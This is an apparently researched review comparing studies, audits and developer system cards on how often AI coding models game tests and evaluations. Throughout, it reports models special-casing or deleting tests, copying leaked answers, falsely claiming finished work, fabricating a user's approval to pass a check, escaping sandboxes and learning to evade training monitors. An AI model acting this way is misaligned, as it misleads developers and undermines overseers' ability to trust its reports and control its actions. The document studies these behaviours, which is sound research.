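| Deleted the test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Used a partial method | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

A partial method works for many of the test cases without solving the general problem. For example, a program might handle small inputs correctly and return zero for all large ones because zero is usually right. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, since it could be a model's best effort. Claude Sonnet 4's reward-hacking rate is about 2% under their definition and about 23% if partial methods count. On the nine faulty problems, where an honest solution could fail, GPT-5 special-cased four, Claude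 three and Gemini two.

The researchers compared three ways to detect gaming: held-out tests, a check for edits to the test files, and an LLM judge that read the problem and the finished code. Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. On review, seven of these had gamed the tests, three used partial methods, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The held-out tests also failed to catch three of Claude's partial solutions, which passed every test because the contest's own tests covered too little. Some runs that used special-casing failed even the visible tests, so a researcher who examined only passing solutions would have missed them.

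The check for edits was less useful. It flagged only Gemini, which sometimes deleted the test script after its solution had passed and once changed the script, but all of those solutions were correct. The LLM judge did best. On the 145 sound problems, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But only 12 of the 308 Codex and Claude runs in this comparison contained gaming. People reviewed the runs that at least one method had flagged but only spot-checked some of the others, so they could have overlooked a case that every method missed.

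Contest solutions are also short and easy to read. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude models to judge runs known to involve cheating, the judges caught 86% to 89% of those on contest problems but only 42% to 65% of those on the open-source issues. In some of the missed runs, the model had defended the change as necessary for compatibility with older code. A low hack rate from an LLM judge on a large project may therefore mean the judge missed many cases.

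Gabor and colleagues compared versions by running ten models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7, 4 and 4.5, Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, in the same simple harness. They found no significant trend over time across all the models. The hack rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models, with Sonnet 3.7 far above the rest on the sound problems. However, the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so newer models could solve more of them honestly and had fewer occasions to cheat. Gabor and colleagues say the cheating may have moved to harder tasks.

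They also argue that correcting a wrong test, which *ImpossibleBench* counts as cheating, can be desirable. Their figures avoid most of that ambiguity but cover only tests the models were given. Claude's partial solutions show that a test suite can pass wrong code even if none of its tests are empty.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 much larger tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature on its own, while the held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires to work together. In a shop program, one visible test might check the discount and another the sales tax, and a held-out test would check an order with both. *SpecBench* defines the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

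Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores, but none closed the gap. The gap also tended to be larger for larger programs. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size was only a rough predictor. The worst gap was 21 points on programs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those of over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no held-out test. Giving agents more rounds of revision didn't reliably shrink the gap.

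A "reward hacking gap" can come from honest failure as well as from cheating. One agent did special-case the tests on a large scale, building a 2,900-line "compiler" that merely looked up memorised test inputs. But an agent that tries honestly and builds a discount feature and a tax feature that don't work together also gets a gap. Weaker models are more likely to fail in this way, so the smaller gaps of stronger models may mainly reflect greater skill. The visible tests are not vacuous, since a program that lacked a feature would fail them, but the developer still ends up with a program that passes them all and doesn't work.

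Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, varied the difficulty of the task directly. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through log files, and left shortcuts within reach. A model might find a leftover file with the answers in it, for example, or a checking script that it could edit. The hard version of each job had the same shortcuts but needed more honest work, with two to ten times as much data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks. Fixed rules searched the logs of commands and file changes for signs of a shortcut. These are the shares of scored attempts with at least one, for nine of the models:

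| Model | Standard version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more often on the hard versions. For each of the two Claude 4.5 models, the increase was too small to be statistically significant, but the pattern across all 13 is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who sees no cheating when trying a new model on a few easy tasks therefore learns little about how it will behave on hard ones.

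Zhong and colleagues found that difficulty had the opposite effect, in that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks. The two results are compatible. In Thaman's hard versions, solving the task honestly takes more work, while the shortcut stays the same. In *ImpossibleBench*, no honest solution can pass the tests, and a model may still need to understand a complicated program before it can game them.

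Much of what Thaman measured isn't test-gaming in the narrow sense. The most common exploits were skipping or faking a required step (31% of exploits) and reading answers from nearby files (24%). In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented plausible performance figures for a model it had never trained, and an automatic check accepted them because it looked only for numbers in the right format. Like an empty test, this produced a result with no real check behind it. But the weak check was part of the experiment, so the run isn't evidence of what checks the model would write.

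Thaman also tried protecting the scoring files and checking each step more strictly. Averaged over all models and tasks, the rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. A newer model could therefore appear more honest only because its evaluators had closed the loopholes.

### Audits of ordinary benchmark runs

Experiments that leave shortcuts in plain view may exaggerate how often models cheat elsewhere. An audit instead looks for cheating in runs meant to measure ability. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do without human help, found many cases this way in 2025. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) mainly concerns o3, and *METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reproduces METR's counts.

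An early version of o3 cheated in eight of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It cheated in all 21 runs of one RE-Bench task, and all eight HCAST cases came from two groups of tasks. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, but notes that the tasks may also have been harder and that the harnesses differed. A single cheating rate for o3 would depend mostly on which tasks were included.

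METR also detected cheating differently on the two sets. On RE-Bench, people examined unusually high scores and then read every run on the tasks where they had found cheating. On HCAST, an LLM judge flagged suspicious runs for people to check. METR compared the high-score method with the judge on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The high-score method found three cases of cheating and the judge found four, out of five found in total. Each method missed cases that the other caught, so the published rates are probably too low.

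In another experiment, METR added a sentence or two to the prompt for one task and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat. Each version had 20 runs:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

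The difference between 70% and 80% is only two runs, so there is no good evidence that any of the additions helped. This seems to conflict with *ImpossibleBench*, where a stricter prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on contest problems. One possible reason is that METR's prompts forbade cheating without offering an alternative, while the strictest *ImpossibleBench* prompt told the model what to do about a flawed test. The model also matters, since o3 cheated on a third of the contest problems even with that prompt.

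METR's later results don't form a steady trend. Gabor and colleagues report that METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs on HCAST and RE-Bench, or 2.3%. Combining the o3 counts from the same two sets gives 47 of 1,215, or 3.9%. GPT-5's rate is lower, but o3's rates on the two sets differed so much that even a small change in the mix of tasks could account for the drop.

METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested in the same harness, but gave no percentage. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task had ruled out. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

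The cheating made Sol's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Sol's time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. It also leaves no data for several of the informative long tasks, so every run on those tasks must have involved cheating. Like the o3 figures, these results are evidence about how a model treats somebody else's scoring. Neither audit examined the quality of tests that the models wrote.

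Models can also cheat by copying a known answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a June 2026 audit by Cursor, which makes a coding assistant and its own model, Composer. The audit covered 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of real bugs that developers have since fixed. An LLM judge found that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Across all 731 runs, the model found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the project's stored history in 9%.

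Cursor then built a strict harness that removed the history and blocked most of the internet. It ran several models in both harnesses on SWE-bench Multilingual, which draws on projects in several programming languages. The scores below come from each model's highest effort setting in the published comparison, where effort roughly means how long the model works on a problem:

| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Difference, in points |
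|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

This is one of the few direct comparisons of three successive releases in one model line. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the score rose by almost 15 points in the standard harness but by only 6 in the strict one. Opus 4.8 also lost more points than Opus 4.7 under the strict harness at every effort setting, though at one setting the difference was only 0.1 points. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 lost less than one point and Opus 4.8 lost 14.1. GPT-5.5 lost no more than GPT-5.4, so the loss didn't grow for every developer's models.

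Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, but the comparison hardly favours its own model, which had the largest loss on SWE-bench Pro, at 20.7 points. A larger concern is that the strict harness also blocks legitimate help, such as online documentation, and Jain treats the score difference only as an approximate measure of leaked answers. In everyday work, a developer may want the agent to find an existing fix. Doing so also leaves the tests alone and usually produces sound code, so a rise in this behaviour is weak evidence about empty tests. One run was closer to test-gaming, because the agent obtained the hidden tests and special-cased an expected error message.

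In the *ProgramBench* experiment with internet access, Yang and colleagues' judges flagged 21% of Opus 4.6's tasks, mostly for looking up source code, although the prompt forbade cheating. The same model's score barely dropped in Cursor's strict harness. The two measurements differ because the judges counted any violation, while Cursor's comparison shows only lookups that changed the score. Rebuilding a whole program is also much harder than fixing one bug. Even Opus 4.7, the best model in the main *ProgramBench* results, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks.

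Some cheating produces code that works but doesn't achieve what the task asked for. Shetty and Jain (2025) audited GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make real software run faster without breaking it. They asked GPT-5 several times whether each model's solution was a hack, giving it the relevant tests, an expert's solution and a list of criteria, and took the majority answer. On average, GPT-5 labelled 30% of a model's attempts as hacks. Of all attempts, 18% were hacks that also passed the correctness tests, and for o3 the share was as high as 30%. Typical hacks stored earlier answers for reuse or tuned the code to the inputs in the speed tests.

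Both techniques can be legitimate in other circumstances, so whether they count as hacks depends heavily on the criteria. Shetty and Jain refined their judge by manually checking hundreds of hacks it had detected, which helps remove false alarms but doesn't reveal the cases it missed. GSO's correctness tests check whether the software still works, and a fake speed-up can leave the output unchanged, so a hack that passes them doesn't show that the tests are empty.

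### Why newer models look better in some studies and worse in others

Two studies look beyond ordinary coding tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers eight settings, some unrelated to coding, and reports that every frontier model tested exploited the specifications and that Grok 4 did so most. *CheatBench* (2026) measures whether agents find and use planted clues to the answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and acted on fewer of those they found. That comparison used 69 examples from photo location, creative writing, protein design and office work, so it concerns a general tendency to take shortcuts and doesn't involve software tests.

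Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often mixed. The results divide as follows:

| Study | Behaviour measured | More gaming in | Less gaming in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing impossible tasks | Stronger models in general | Newer Claude models than Sonnet 3.7 |
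| Gabor and colleagues | Special-casing and tampering on contest problems | No clear trend overall | Newer Claude reasoning models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gap between visible and held-out pass rates | Weaker models | Stronger models |
| Thaman | Shortcuts in multi-step jobs | o3 than o1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 than Sonnet 3.7 |
| METR | Exploits and forbidden strategies | GPT-5.6 Sol than other public models tested | None reported |
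| Jain | Score lost when known fixes are blocked | Opus 4.8 than Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 than GPT-5.4, slightly |
| Yang and colleagues | Forbidden lookups | Three stronger models | GPT-5 mini |
| *CheatBench* | Use of planted clues outside coding | Newer models | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The audit by Shetty and Jain is not in the table because it doesn't compare successive versions.

The Claude results seem to conflict because they concern different behaviour. Three studies found less special-casing, tampering or similar conduct in releases after Sonnet 3.7, while Cursor found that Opus 4.8 copied known fixes more than Opus 4.6 did. Gabor and colleagues turned off web search, and Thaman's agents had no internet connection, so neither experiment could detect that kind of copying. In Cursor's standard harness, an agent that found the real fix had no need to tamper with anything. Newer Claude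 models may well tamper less than older ones while looking up existing fixes more often.

Starting the comparison at Sonnet 3.7 also makes the improvement look larger. In Thaman's results, the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet used shortcuts in 0.6% of attempts on the standard jobs, compared with 3.9% for Sonnet 3.7 and none for Sonnet 4.5. Much of the decline therefore reversed a rise that came with one unusually bad release. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from o1 to o3 in Thaman's experiment, may have fallen with GPT-5 in METR's runs, and was high again with GPT-5.6 Sol. Release dates alone would not have predicted these changes. Thaman links higher rates to heavier use of reinforcement learning.

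Greater skill can raise or lower a model's hack rate. A stronger model solves more tasks honestly, so it has fewer reasons to cheat, which probably helps explain the lower rates on fixed sets of solvable problems. But it is also better at finding answers and loopholes. *ImpossibleBench* removes the first effect because its tasks cannot be solved honestly, and stronger models generally cheated more on it. *SpecBench* counts failed integration as gaming, so it favours skilled models even if they are no more honest than weak ones.

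Comparing two versions on the same tasks can therefore mislead if the tasks are much easier for one of them. Reporting the hack rate separately for tasks that neither version can solve honestly would reduce this problem. The detector would also have to count failed attempts to game the tests, since some runs in *EvilGenie* special-cased the tests and still failed them.

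## Developers' own tests before each release

AI companies test their models for cheating before release and publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities, risks and behaviour. A card can compare a new model with older ones if the company reruns the same test on them, but the tests change across Anthropic's cards, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Some measure whether a model cheats to pass impossible tasks, and others whether it uses leaked answers without saying so or breaks out of its test environment. A model with a low rate on any of these could still write many vacuous tests.

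### Sonnet 3.7 and the corrected Claude 4 figures

In the Claude 4 card, quoted by Taucher (2025) on a forum for users of the Lean programming language, Anthropic acknowledged that the previous generation's Sonnet 3.7 tended to pass tests by hard-coding the expected values and by special-casing, which here means writing code that isn't general enough. For example, a function meant to take 20% off every price might subtract a flat 20, which is right for a price of 100 but turns 50 into 30 instead of 40. In the independent experiments, hard-coding and insufficiently general code both mostly count as special-casing. Sonnet 3.7 also edited tests, and in the experiment by Zhong and colleagues it reversed an assertion.

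Anthropic's original card for the Claude 4 models (2025) gave some wrong numbers for an evaluation called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Anthropic published the right ones on 5 August 2025, in an addendum for Opus 4.1, and corrected the original card on 2 September. The card had been public since at least 26 May, the date of Taucher's post, so the wrong numbers stood for more than three months. Anyone who compares a later model with Claude 4 needs the corrected card or the addendum. Second-hand tables may also contain wrong numbers. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* (Liu and Hu, 2026) compiles figures from the cards for Sonnet 3.7 to Mythos Preview and refers readers to the cards for the authoritative numbers.

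Published figures can also change because the developer gets better at spotting cheating. In the Sonnet 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered a score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 82.62% to 82.07% after an improved check found 11 problems the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still got five right.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains another correction, which involved tests of whether models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they process. The security firm Gray Swan had labelled some runs in earlier cards "without thinking", but a changed default had left the models' step-by-step reasoning switched on. Neither of these corrections concerns software tests, but the same mistakes could easily distort a hack rate.

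### Impossible tasks, with and without a warning

The most useful figures for comparing two models come from the Mythos Preview card of April 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 impossible coding problems, first without special instructions and then with an anti-hack prompt, which tells the model not to cheat. It did the same with impossible tasks in a graphical user interface, where the model works through windows and buttons. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on the card, gives these hack rates:

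| Evaluation | Model | Date | No warning | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible interface tasks | Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Impossible interface tasks | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview's rate of gaming the coding problems was a sixth lower than Opus 4.6's without the warning and almost half lower with it. It still gamed one problem in five when warned. Most of the improvement is therefore in how the model responds to an explicit rule. Without such a rule in the instructions, a developer who switched models would get only the smaller gain.

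The warning didn't always help. On the interface tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more often when told not to. That may be chance, but in METR's experiment with o3, forbidding a behaviour also did not reliably reduce it. An instruction that works on one model or kind of task may not work on another.

The differences on the coding problems may also be less reliable than they look. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, so each may have come from 40 runs, although a larger number could produce the same percentages. With 40 runs each, the gap between the models without the warning would be 18 runs against 15, which could easily be luck. The gap with the warning would be 15 against 8, which is stronger evidence but still not conclusive.

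These rates are weak evidence of how often either model cheats in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. *Section 4a*, from the same set of notes, describes ratings of coding behaviour on a scale from 0 to 10. Mythos Preview matched or beat Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on all six qualities rated, and scored 10 for safety and, in one set-up, for honesty. A model can therefore score 10 for honesty in one evaluation and still game more than a third of the problems in another. A score of 10 also leaves no room for a later version to show progress.

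The table is difficult to extend to other releases. Anthropic also examined reward hacking in its cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but rates from different cards are comparable only if the tasks, instructions and scoring stayed the same. The contents list of the later Mythos 5.1 card has no heading for impossible coding problems. The closest headings cover cheating during training and copying answers. The list also has no heading for the quality of the tests a model writes, though a broader section could include a result on this.

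Three weeks after that card, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it had broadened its alignment testing, which looks for behaviour that users and developers don't want. The testing now covers impossible tasks, longer tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, though Anthropic says it still has limits. The change should make the testing more informative, but results for Opus 5.5 won't be directly comparable with the series above unless Anthropic also runs the older models on the new tasks.

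### Leaked answers and honest reports

Progress has been uneven on one measure in the Mythos 5.1 card. A coding environment sometimes contains the answer by accident, for example in a leftover file, and a model may use it without telling the user. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did this much less often than Opus 5, released in July 2026, but about as often as earlier models.

Whether Mythos 5.1 counts as progress on this measure depends on which models it is compared with. It copied silently much less often than Opus 5, but about as often as the models before Opus 5. The same is true of Sonnet 3.7 in the independent studies. A model could lower its rate either by copying less or by admitting it more often. The second also helps developers, because an admitted copy is easy to check.

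The result partly explains a conflict with outside evidence. Cursor audited benchmark runs and concluded that reward hacking is "far more common" in newer models than in older ones, while Anthropic's rates on impossible coding problems fell. Cursor mainly measured whether models retrieved known fixes, which is closer to using a leaked answer than to gaming an impossible test. Anthropic's own results on leaked answers show no steady improvement either.

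The Mythos 5.1 card's other findings on honesty are also mixed. Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished a task and ignored explicit constraints less often than previous models. Both improvements matter to developers who accept a model's report that all tests pass without checking it. But Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, meaning that it more often followed instructions to state something it knew to be false when it judged the falsehood to be fairly harmless.

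Many of these findings come from an automated audit. For each model, Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions in which an investigator model plays the user, sets up tools and tries to draw out bad behaviour. The sessions start from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most written by hand, and some take place inside Claude Code. A separate judge model scores each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour, including many that have nothing to do with the scenario. This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, and Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. On overall misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Opus 5.5 then had the best scores of any model up to its release.

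Anthropic also monitors how its staff use a model before release, which gives a rough idea of how often the model gets round restrictions in real work. In one case, Fable 5.1 tried to delete something to free up computing power, and a check required the user's explicit approval. The model made up a quotation in which the user approved the deletion. This is much like gaming a test, because the check passed without the approval it was meant to confirm.

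Anthropic found workarounds of this general kind in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A completion is a single model response, and one task can involve many, so the share of tasks affected could be higher. The figure also includes only the workarounds that the monitoring caught. It isn't comparable to the 37.5% for impossible problems, which is measured per attempt on tasks designed to have no honest solution.

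### Breaking out of the sandbox

The largest fall in any of these measures concerns the sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep a model away from other files and systems. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and ran more than 1,800 scenarios in it, most of which a model could solve only by getting out. These resemble impossible coding tasks, since the honest course is usually to stop and explain the problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

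| Model | Date | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September 2026 | 5.1% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 3.1% |

The rate fell from 39% to 3.1% over three successive Mythos releases in five months. Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 each accounted for about half of the drop. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 differ by about four scenarios in 1,800, which is negligible.

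The fall is too large to be chance, but it is evidence about whether models respect boundaries, and a model can stay inside its sandbox while special-casing every test there. The table does suggest that newer models more often give up on a task when the only way to finish it is forbidden. A developer would want the same response to a test that can't be passed without cheating. New results on impossible coding problems would show whether the improvement carries over to that situation.

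All of these comparisons are between Claude models, so they can't show whether Anthropic's models cheat more or less than OpenAI's or Google's. Hack rates from different companies' cards can't settle this either unless the companies used the same tasks, instructions and scoring. For now, the shared tasks in the independent experiments are a better basis for comparing companies, although most of the models tested are older.

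### Can developers assess themselves?

Anthropic chooses its evaluations, decides when to change them and trains the models being tested. Any of these could lower a measured rate without making the model more honest in a customer's project. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results.

Anthropic says it tries to keep its alignment evaluations separate from its training. Except where the Mythos 5.1 card notes otherwise, none of the alignment evaluations it reports share tools, prompts or detailed scenarios with training, and many cover behaviour that training doesn't directly target. This is a reasonable answer to the concern that the models were simply trained on the tests, but it implies that some evaluations use different tasks to test behaviour that training does target. That isn't a problem in itself, since customers presumably want models to be trained not to cheat. However,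 it is unclear whether the evaluations differ enough from the training tasks to show that what the models learned also applies to unfamiliar work.

It is harder for outsiders to check how Anthropic chose what to publish. The Mythos 5.1 card does include many unflattering results, including the slight decline from Opus 5 and the greater willingness to state falsehoods. Anthropic also had Mythos 5, an earlier model, compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Its output described the draft as accurate, with reservations about "selection rather than accuracy". For example, the draft left out two other observations that staff had grouped with a reported sandbox incident. Anthropic replied that it needed permission from third parties to describe them and considered neither as worrying as the incident it reported.

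A review by Anthropic's own model is a weak substitute for an independent one, because models can favour output from their own model family. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Mythos 5.1 was not the reviewer here, but the finding is still a reason to use outside graders as well.

Outside organisations also test the models, though often for something other than cheating. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and used five tasks, mainly to judge whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The evaluation therefore does not verify Anthropic's figures for cheating.

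Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators have also caught recent incidents that its own evaluations missed. One partner let Fable 5.1 send code from a sandbox to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model wrote code that fetched files it should not have been able to reach. The partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rates the incident as minor, partly because the model didn't hide what it had done. It also says its audit has little coverage of very long tasks and of several models working together. A low rate in the company's own tests is therefore better evidence about common behaviour in short tasks than about rare behaviour in long ones.

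The tests also mostly cover the model itself, under various harnesses and instructions, rather than finished products such as Claude Code. The difference can be considerable with Fable 5.1, because when its safeguards block a request that looks like hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In one set of coding scenarios with hidden attacks, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1. Ordinary coding should trigger the safeguards far less often, but a developer who works on security software may be using an older model than the one the card describes.

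A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic looks for this with tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether it makes the results look better or worse, or by how much.

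The objection is serious for Mythos 5.2, which has the highest awareness and the lowest rate of sandbox escapes. But awareness doesn't easily explain the earlier improvement. Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the share of transcripts with high awareness rose by only one percentage point, while the escape rate fell from 21% to 3.3%. The awareness and escape figures come from different sets of scenarios, so Opus 5.5 could still have been quicker to recognise the sandbox as a test. Anthropic could check this by comparing escape rates in runs with and without signs of test awareness.

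## What developers find when they monitor training runs

Developers can also look for cheating in the records of a model's training. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts a very large number of tasks. Each attempt is an episode and receives a score, called a reward. Training then makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A task together with its files, tools and scoring is an environment. People can't read all the episodes, so Anthropic screens them with classifiers, here LLM judges that each look for one kind of behaviour. The published rate is the share of screened episodes that the classifier flagged.

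### Why these rates are so low

Unlike impossible tasks, most training tasks presumably have an honest solution, and many offer no shortcut. A cheating rate calculated over all training episodes therefore depends on how often the model has a chance to cheat, as well as how often it takes that chance.

Anthropic's results on the misuse of login credentials differed widely between a designed test and training. In the test, models had to work in a graphical interface behind a login screen without being given a password. Every production Claude model tested, including Mythos 5.1, tried to log in by guessing on 100% of attempts. During training, a classifier for the misuse of credentials flagged only 0.43% of Mythos 5.1's episodes. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, which explains some of the gap, but most training tasks also have no login screen.

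Screening can catch behaviour that is too rare to appear in a few hundred test runs, or that nobody thought to test for. But the model changes throughout training, so the rates partly describe intermediate versions that customers never use. Outsiders also can't repeat the measurement, because the environments are private.

### Attempts to cheat and cheating that earned a reward

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, compares Mythos 5.1 with Claude models released since Opus 4.6:

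| Behaviour | Episodes in the denominator | Earlier models | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned a reward | A large family of coding environments | 0.12% to 0.44% | about 0.06% |
| Attempts to cheat | Environments shared with the most recent models | up to about 28% | about 20% |
| Final report contradicts the model's actions | Environments shared with the earliest models | 0.59% (Opus 4.6), 0.46% (Sonnet 4.6), 0.16% to 0.30% (later models) | 0.18% |
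| Misuse of credentials | A fixed set of older environments | below 0.01% | none |

For the first two rows, Claude Opus 4.8 looked for episodes in which the model being trained tried to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials, then judged whether the attempt had earned a reward. Mythos 5.1 had about six cases of rewarded cheating per 10,000 coding episodes, compared with 12 to 44 for the earlier models. In the shared environments, it had about 2,000 attempts per 10,000 episodes.

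The two numbers differ so much because an attempt succeeds only if the answer is within reach, the model finds and uses it, and the scoring accepts the result. The classifier also counts a broad range of behaviour as an attempt. Suppose a model writing the discount function searches the project's folders for tests it hasn't seen. It may be looking for the expected answers, or only checking how the project usually tests its code. If it finds nothing and writes the correct formula, the episode could count as an attempt but not as rewarded cheating. Anthropic says that whether such behaviour is bad often depends heavily on the context.

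The gap is much smaller with a narrower definition. In about 0.05% of all episodes in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model tried to get around network restrictions and download something that would shorten the task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of all episodes, or about one in five of those where it tried.

Better-protected environments can lower the rate of rewarded cheating, as they did in Thaman's experiment. Mythos 5.1's rate of rewarded cheating was at most half that of the best earlier model, while its rate of attempts was at most about 30% lower than the others'. The two figures cover different sets of environments, so they don't show exactly how much of the improvement came from the model. The model still looked for outside answers in about a fifth of the shared episodes.

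None of this measures vacuous tests. A model can write a test with no assertion, special-case a visible test or delete one without taking anything from outside the task. The classifier targets behaviour closer to the lookups of known fixes that Cursor counted. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in an environment where it could redefine the function that runs the tests so that wrong code passed. This classifier would miss that loophole. They also found that a model can learn to evade a monitor that penalises it during training, so a fall in flags doesn't always mean a fall in cheating.

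Anthropic's earlier reviews mention tampering but give no rate. Mythos Preview sometimes deleted failing tests without fixing the underlying problem, and Anthropic saw some cases of Opus 5 editing or deleting tests to pass. Opus 5 also frequently added things the user hadn't requested, including tests. In one episode, a user asked only for an explanation of some code, and the model fixed a bug and added six tests. This is evidence about how many tests a model writes, but it doesn't show whether they check anything.

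### False reports and the problem of different training tasks

The classifier for false reports looks for contradictions between a model's report and what it did, such as a report that it ran the tests when it didn't. The classifier flags only clear contradictions, so the true rates of false reporting are probably higher.

The rate fell by more than two thirds from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1, but most of the drop happened soon after Sonnet 4.6. Later models had rates of 0.16% to 0.30%, so at least one of them had a slightly lower rate than Mythos 5.1.

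A comparison like this is seriously confounded because Anthropic trains each model on a different mix of environments. If a later mix has fewer tasks that lead models to exaggerate, the rate falls even if the model hasn't changed. For example, Opus 4.6's rate of false reports was 0.59% in the shared environments and about 0.45% over its full training mix, with the same classifier. Mythos 5.1 had no credential flags in the older environments but a rate of 0.43% over its full mix, which includes newer ones.

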